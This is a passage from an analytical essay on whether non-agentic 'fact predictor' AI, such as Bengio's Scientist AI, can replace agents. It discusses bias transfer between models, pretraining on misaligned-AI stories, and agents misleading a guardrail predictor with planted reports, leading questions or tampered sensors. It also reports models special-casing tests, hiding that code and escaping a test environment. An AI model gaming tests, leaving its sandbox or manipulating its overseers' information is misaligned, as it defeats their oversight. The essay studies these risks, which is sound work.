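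Developers could use a rewriting model unrelated to the predictor, and the design's preference for training from scratch should help. But ordinary prose can carry a bias from one model family to another even after filtering. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found that such a bias leaves a trace across the whole dataset. They compared the average meaning of the suspect answers with that of clean answers to the same questions and looked for the words closest to the difference. When they had a clean copy of the teacher, this method identified the right topic for 97 per cent of the biases, with false alarms in 7 per cent of cases. When they didn't know the teacher, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent. All their datasets came entirely from biased teachers, and a bias in a small part of the data would be harder to find.

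None of these experiments tested a system that only estimates whether statements are true. Such a system would not report a favourite animal, but it might learn to assign too high a probability to statements that flatter dolphins or, if the rewriting model was misaligned, to underestimate harms. Under the exact posterior, odd wording would be evidence about the writer and not about dolphins, but a trained network might let the wording affect its estimates about dolphins too, since these results show that networks can learn more from a text's wording than its meaning.

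Developers may also train the predictor on another model's probabilities to save money, but this can make the predictor misaligned if the other model is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes one test in which an aligned student wrote its own training text and a misaligned teacher only scored the words. The student became misaligned even though a filter removed misaligned outputs before each update.

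### Stories about misbehaving AI

People have written a lot about AIs that lie and seize power, and a model trained on this writing might come to behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training four models from scratch on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. The team then gave each model short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action. The team had generated extra training documents about scenarios similar to those in the first set of questions, but not about scenarios similar to those in the second.

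| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Existing text about AI seems to make these models choose misaligned actions more often, since removing it lowered the rate on both sets. Adding more bad stories had a small effect on the first set and none on the second. After further training as assistants, the model that had read the extra bad stories chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of good stories lasted better through this training. When the team instructed the finished assistants to behave well, the model trained on good stories chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for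 the model trained on ordinary text.

The models were small, each scenario offered only two choices, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs. The filter also removed neutral writing about AI, so the model trained on the filtered data may have done better partly because it knew less about the misaligned options.

The result is natural for a text predictor, which predicts how an AI assistant will behave based on its training text. *Simulators vs Agents* observes that such a model may behave well only because it simulates a well-behaved character.

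A fact predictor never plays the character in a story. Recording stories as claims should therefore protect it better here than it would against traits hidden in wording, but nobody has tested this yet.

The remedies that worked for text predictors could harm a fact predictor. A fact predictor used as a guardrail has to recognise how agents misbehave, and removing text about AI would deprive it of the information it needs to do so. Adding millions of invented reports of well-behaved AI would be worse if the predictor treated them as real, because it would then underestimate the danger from real agents. If the reports were labelled as invented, they would have little effect, good or bad.

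### Planted claims and leading questions

An agent might also try to change a predictor's answers on purpose. For example, to convince people that a new bridge design was safe, a company's agent could publish favourable reports under many names. A text predictor would tend to repeat them. A fact predictor would record each report as a claim, but it would still have to estimate how much evidence the reports together provide that the design is safe.

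Suppose the design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an independent engineer would report favourably 80 per cent of the time if it is safe and 40 per cent if it isn't. After ten favourable reports from independent engineers, the probability that it is safe is 99.9 per cent. But if there was a 10 per cent chance, before anyone read the reports, that a single agent wrote all ten and would have done so whether or not the design was safe, the probability is only 66 per cent. A predictor that records who said what can make this correction, but it will do so only if the data contain signs that the ten names might belong to one author, and a capable agent would try to remove those signs.

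An accurate record of a source can also be misleading. If an agent persuades a respected engineer to write the report, the predictor will correctly record the engineer as the author. To avoid being misled, it would have to infer that someone else had influenced her.

Measurements need the same caution as claims. Hubinger and colleagues retell an example in which a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. Anyone who predicts only the camera's image will predict that nothing has changed. Scientist AI's data record direct measurements as facts. If developers record that the camera showed a diamond, the predictor can still consider whether a thief has taken it. If they record that the diamond is in the vault, the data will present a falsehood as fact. Developers therefore have to limit factual entries to what the instrument showed, especially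 if an agent could tamper with it.

An agent that can't alter the training data may still choose what to ask the predictor. If a dam has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, an agent that wants it approved can ask only about the next year and show officials the answer, 1 per cent. The chance of failure over 50 years is 39 per cent. Both predictions are accurate, and no way of recording the training data would stop the agent from misleading officials this way. Officials would have to ask their own questions, or the scaffold would have to add standard questions about longer periods and other harms.

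Claims can also enter through the wording of a question. An agent might ask how likely the dam is to fail given that its inspectors found no cracks. The predictor has to accept that premise if the scaffold passes it on as a fact, but can allow for the chance that the agent lied if the scaffold records it as the agent's claim. Distinguishing claims from facts protects the predictor well here, as long as the scaffold does it as strictly for questions as for training data.

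Bengio and colleagues require that no adversary has curated the training data. This is reasonable for a first safety argument, but it is hard to meet in a world that also has agents, because a developer who gathers public text can't know the intentions of everyone who wrote it. The developer could use only older text and trusted sources, but the predictor would then know less about new diseases, new software and, most importantly for a guardrail, the newest agents.

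### A test with known falsehoods

Researchers could measure the protection in a small invented world whose facts they control. They would write thousands of documents about it, with the usual mixture of knowledge, error and opinion, and then let agents add documents meant to make 100 false statements seem true. They would train one network on the raw text and another on the same documents recorded as claims, then train two more in the same ways without the agents' documents. All four networks would estimate the probability of each of the 100 targeted statements and of similar false statements that the agents had ignored.

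If the agents raised the text predictor's average estimate for the targeted statements from 20 to 60 per cent, but the fact predictor's only from 20 to 30, and the other estimates did not change, recording claims would have removed three quarters of the effect. The same set-up could test hidden traits by comparing a biased model's conversion of the documents into claims with a neutral model's. The agents would need to know how the researchers record the data and have time to adapt, because real-world agents could read about the design and write their documents accordingly.

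## Whether predictors can do the work for which people build agents

If a person using a predictor could do most of what customers want from an agent, developers would have less reason to build agents and might build fewer. Agents would then have less influence on predictors. In the earlier calculation with twenty agents, replacing half of them with predictors roughly halved the risk of catastrophe. If predictors are a poor substitute, people will keep building agents, and the world will probably contain both.

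### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two main reasons to expect agents to win. The first is that a person who has to approve every action slows everything down. Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If approval takes a fraction *h* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

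1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*h*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make it more than twice as fast.

The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose a customs office takes nine minutes to assess a container and an officer takes one more minute to approve the result. Removing the officer would save a tenth of the time. If an AI makes the assessment 100 times faster, the whole process takes 65.4 seconds, 60 of which are the officer's. Removing her would then make it about twelve times faster.

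People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the person on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People who only approve suggestions can also lose the skill needed to spot a bad one.

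Branwen adds that customers want results, and a prediction is only a means to them. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which took account of how recommendations changed what users did later. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single improvement in two years, and said that the system could lead users towards a different state. YouTube therefore succeeded commercially with a kind of training that the rules for Scientist AI forbid.

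The argument about speed is convincing for share trading and for defending computers against fast attacks. It is weak where the work is slow. If a drug trial takes three years, a day spent approving its design adds about 0.1 per cent to the total time. Branwen also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to remain.

### Learning by choosing what to learn

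The second, more ambitious reason is Branwen's argument that agents will be better even at prediction, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs about ten tests if it chooses each dose to halve the remaining range, but roughly a thousand if it picks doses at random.

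AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is one of the essay's main examples. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of human players. Playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman strength and took it into positions that no human game in its data had reached. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain poor strategies, because people rarely use those strategies and the data contain few examples of the right reply.

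Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do as well as a tool where action is useless and better where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also compares only what the two systems can achieve, so an agent could do better by this standard and still be more expensive or more dangerous.

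Much of the essay's evidence concerns choices that involve no goal in the outside world. Its list of useful "actions" includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input. Base models already use attention, and Bengio's group does not regard them as goal-directed. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a design that could make such choices too, by spending longer on hard questions and actively searching for theories it had overlooked. They would also let developers use reinforcement learning to tune training settings, provided the environment was a fixed body of data inside the computer.

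The disagreement is therefore about experiments in the outside world, where choosing well can save a lot of time. But choosing an experiment and carrying it out are separate jobs. A predictor could estimate what testing each dose would reveal, and a chemist could then test the most informative one. She could halve the range without giving the system a goal or access to the laboratory.

A rival view is that agents and predictors will specialise. Training a large network to predict a fixed body of data turns computing power into knowledge very efficiently, so such networks might supply most of the intelligence that agents use. If so, predictors would not fall behind, but people would still connect them to agents.

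### Whether training for results creates drive

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers could not keep capable AI as a docile tool even if they wanted to, because as training makes AIs more effective, they tend to become more driven and behave more like agents.

One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected instead of solving the general problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid this code in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat. Another example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. The page also cites METR's measurements of how long a task AIs can complete, arguing that longer tasks require more initiative.

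These cases are good evidence that training for results can produce unwanted persistence. But they all involve models trained on instructions and rewards, so they provide little evidence about a network that learned only to estimate probabilities, however accurate it became. The argument applies to predictors only if developers cannot make them as useful without training them for results.

The forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* suggests why predictors might not be able to do the work of agents. A system that sets its own subgoals can work backwards from its goal and divide a hard problem into easier ones, as people do. The post predicts that this ability will be useful enough that developers will build it in. One commenter objected that language models had shown far less drive than the theory predicted, since they answer and then stop. Another replied that within weeks of getting access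 to a language model in June 2020, people had connected it to a command line. Both comments can be right, because a model may have no drive of its own while its users want an agent enough to build one around it.

### What reward training adds to a base model

If reward training created most of an agent's ability, a predictor without it would always be far behind, but if it mainly made existing ability more reliable, the base model would already have the knowledge. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested which is true in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using mathematics, programming and questions about images, where a program can check the answers and reward the correct ones.

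They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, by the formula used earlier for the twenty agents.

In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

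| Stage of reward training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems that the model could solve at all. The pattern was similar in other model families and with six training algorithms. On a set of 30 hard competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training helps models find good answers more efficiently but does not teach them fundamentally new reasoning.

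A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest of the school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and it produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

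#### Later results

Several later papers found conditions under which reward training does add to what a model can do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had learned. (This Yue is Xiang Yue, who did not work on the earlier paper.) They trained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reward training on problems of that length then improved the models' success on a single attempt, but not their success within 128 attempts. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, extended the range of problems they could solve, even to those with 15 to 20 operations.

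The models also needed some earlier exposure to a subject. Reward training extended their skills to a new setting when that setting made up 1 per cent of the original data, but not when it made up 0.1 per cent or less. On this account, the two sides had been studying different cases. Standard mathematics problems are common in ordinary training data, so reward training has little to add.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested models that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the reward-trained model solved 81 and the starting model solved 77. On a single attempt, the starting model did slightly better, at 36 per cent against 34. Yue and colleagues found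 the reverse pattern.

The gain is small, however. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. The starting model was also not a pure predictor, because it had already learned to follow instructions. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model shifting weight among strategies it already had.

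Reward training gets stuck when a problem is too hard. A common method scores each attempt by how much its reward exceeds the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by showing the model a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems at the edge of its ability before applying reward training. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

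This shows that developers can push a model beyond its starting range, but the new material came from a teacher. A predictor could also learn from worked solutions, since they are more data to explain, so the result is weaker support for agents than the headline figure suggests.

As of June 2026, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) still described the question as contested. Qu argues in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that it has no general answer, because the effect of reward training depends on what the base model can already do. Reward training makes complete solutions more frequent if the model already produces some, but a model that has every necessary skill and never combines them may get no reward to learn from. In experiments with three small models, some that performed each step reliably still failed to learn the combination. A modest number of worked examples that combined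 the steps was enough to make later reward training effective.

#### What this means for a predictor

Together, the experiments favour the view that most of the knowledge is present before reward training begins. They give less support to the idea that predictors can replace agents. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program can do that for code with good tests, but a company cannot carry out a merger 256 times and keep the best result.

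Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a system performs each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and cannot recover from an error, it completes a 50-step task about 0.5 per cent of the time. If it performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 61 per cent of the time. Training that improves reliability without teaching new skills could therefore make a useless agent valuable.

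The models in these experiments were also small. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. The newest leading agents have probably had much more reward training than these models. None of the models tested was a fact predictor like Scientist AI.

### Science without agents

Bengio and his colleagues make their best case for doing without agents when they discuss science. In their 2025 paper, they argue that a system doesn't need human-like agency to generate hypotheses or design good experiments. Its predictions would be enough to rank possible experiments by how much they would reveal, as in the earlier example of an agent's habit of cheating. People would then decide which experiments to run.

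The ranking can account for the time and money each experiment requires. Suppose one experiment would provide 0.5 bits of information on average and take ten weeks, while another would provide 0.2 bits and take one week. The second yields four times as much information per week, so a laboratory with little time should start with it. The people in charge can also reject an experiment for reasons the ranking leaves out, such as the risk to volunteers.

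Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. Height represents a theory's probability, and the explorer can measure it only at places already visited, so a high peak may remain undiscovered. They would start the search from all existing human theories so that the system overlooks nothing scientists have already proposed. This would make it a useful assistant from the start, but would not guarantee that it finds better theories.

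In *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, an essay for *Time*, Bengio hopes that such a system would help to find new drugs, treatments for chronic diseases and perhaps a room-temperature superconductor. Amdahl's law often favours his proposal in these fields, because the slowest step is the laboratory work or the clinical trial. Suppose a project takes 60 weeks of laboratory work, 38 weeks of analysis and two weeks of human decisions. A predictor that made the analysis almost instant would cut the total from 100 weeks to 62, and removing the human decisions as well would save only two more. But if robots reduced the laboratory work to four weeks, the two weeks of human decisions would be a third of the total, and the pressure to remove people would return.

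Practical results so far are mixed. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network operationally alongside its physics-based model. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and a program feeds each prediction back in to get the next one. The program is a scaffold in a sense, but it chooses nothing, so this is a success for prediction without agency.

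In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting political and economic events, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth. It divides a question into smaller jobs and gives them to several language models. The system is at least slightly agentic because it decides what to look up before it answers, although its only output is a probability. This supports Branwen's claim that action improves prediction, but the system's actions are mild, such as searching for news.

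Agents have had more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that these agents found it harder to judge which ideas and results were sound than to carry out the work. Bengio wants a predictor to supply that kind of judgement.

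### What companies are buying

Companies are adopting agents without waiting for a comparison with predictors. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37 per cent.

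The first figure supports the prediction that customers will prefer agents. The second suggests that many have adopted them before seeing clear financial benefits, perhaps because they expect agents to improve or fear that competitors will get ahead. Neither figure shows how the same firms would have done with a predictor and a member of staff. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly says that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

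The choice also depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose an agent saves a company £40 a task compared with a member of staff using a predictor, but once in 2,000 tasks it causes £100,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is £50 a task, so the predictor is cheaper for the company if it has to pay for the damage, and the agent is cheaper if the victims pay. A law that made companies liable could change their choice even if predictors got no better, although it would work poorly for disasters that cost more than a company could pay.

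### Whether developers and governments would hold back

Even developers who would prefer a world without powerful agents may build them. Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if both sold only predictors and 8 if both sold agents. If only one sold agents, it would earn 14 and the other would earn 3. Each company earns more by selling agents whatever the other does, so both end up with 8. An enforceable rule against selling agents would leave both better off, with 10 each.

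Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed such a rule in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that governments should stop developers from building them. He would reinforce the ban with limits on computation. People could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. A program that predicts how proteins fold is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A predictor such as Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but have no autonomy.

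The proposal would leave most useful AI legal, but a customer can make a general predictor autonomous by adding a short scaffold, so a rule that applied only to developers would not be enough. Other rules would also have to cover some dangerous systems. For example, an autonomous agent that only broke into computers could do great harm but might be too narrow to fall under the ban.

Bengio favours limits on agents as well as an alternative to them. In 2025 he and his colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which people should carefully assess the risk of a potentially catastrophic experiment before running it. They pointed out that scientists already apply the principle to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to plans for altering the climate. Where people do build agents, Bengio and his colleagues suggested limiting each one to a narrow field, a small range of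 actions and short-term plans. In the *Time* essay, Bengio urged policymakers to support general AI systems that do not act like agents. But he acknowledged an "immense" commercial drive to release agents and complained that most countries cared more about speeding up AI than about regulating it.

In 2026, developers showed that they can stop, at least for a while. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, testing and running its most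 capable models with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses matter because they applied to reward training and tool use, the two things that do most to turn a predictor into an agent. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its competitors kept working, which is evidence against the claim that commercial pressure makes restraint impossible.

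But the companies paused after things had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Both companies were trying to make their agents safer, and neither proposed to sell predictors instead. Semafor had also reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise and would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pauses are therefore better evidence that companies will delay an agent they know is faulty than that they will give up agents in general.

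### A trial of predictors against agents

A direct comparison could show how much people would lose by not using agents. A shipping company might randomly assign 900 disrupted deliveries to three groups. Managers would handle the first group alone and the second with the help of a predictor, and an agent would handle the third. For each group, the company would record how many deliveries arrived on time, what each one cost, and any resulting harm to other people.

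Suppose managers alone delivered 60 per cent on time, managers with the predictor 78 per cent, and the agent 80 per cent. The predictor would then provide nine tenths of the agent's improvement over managers alone, and the company would lose little under a rule against such agents. If a later generation of both systems raised the last two figures to 80 and 95 per cent, the predictor's share would fall to four sevenths. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as the systems improved, because the gap should grow if Branwen's argument is right.

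They would also need to include both work where seconds matter, such as responding to an attack on a computer network, and slow work, such as planning laboratory experiments. The answer may well differ between the two. Governments could then restrict agents where predictors do nearly as well and concentrate on guarding agents elsewhere. The predictor in the trial would have to be trained without rewards. Testing a reward-trained model that only gives advice would show how well people work with an agent's abilities, but not whether a pure predictor could match those abilities.
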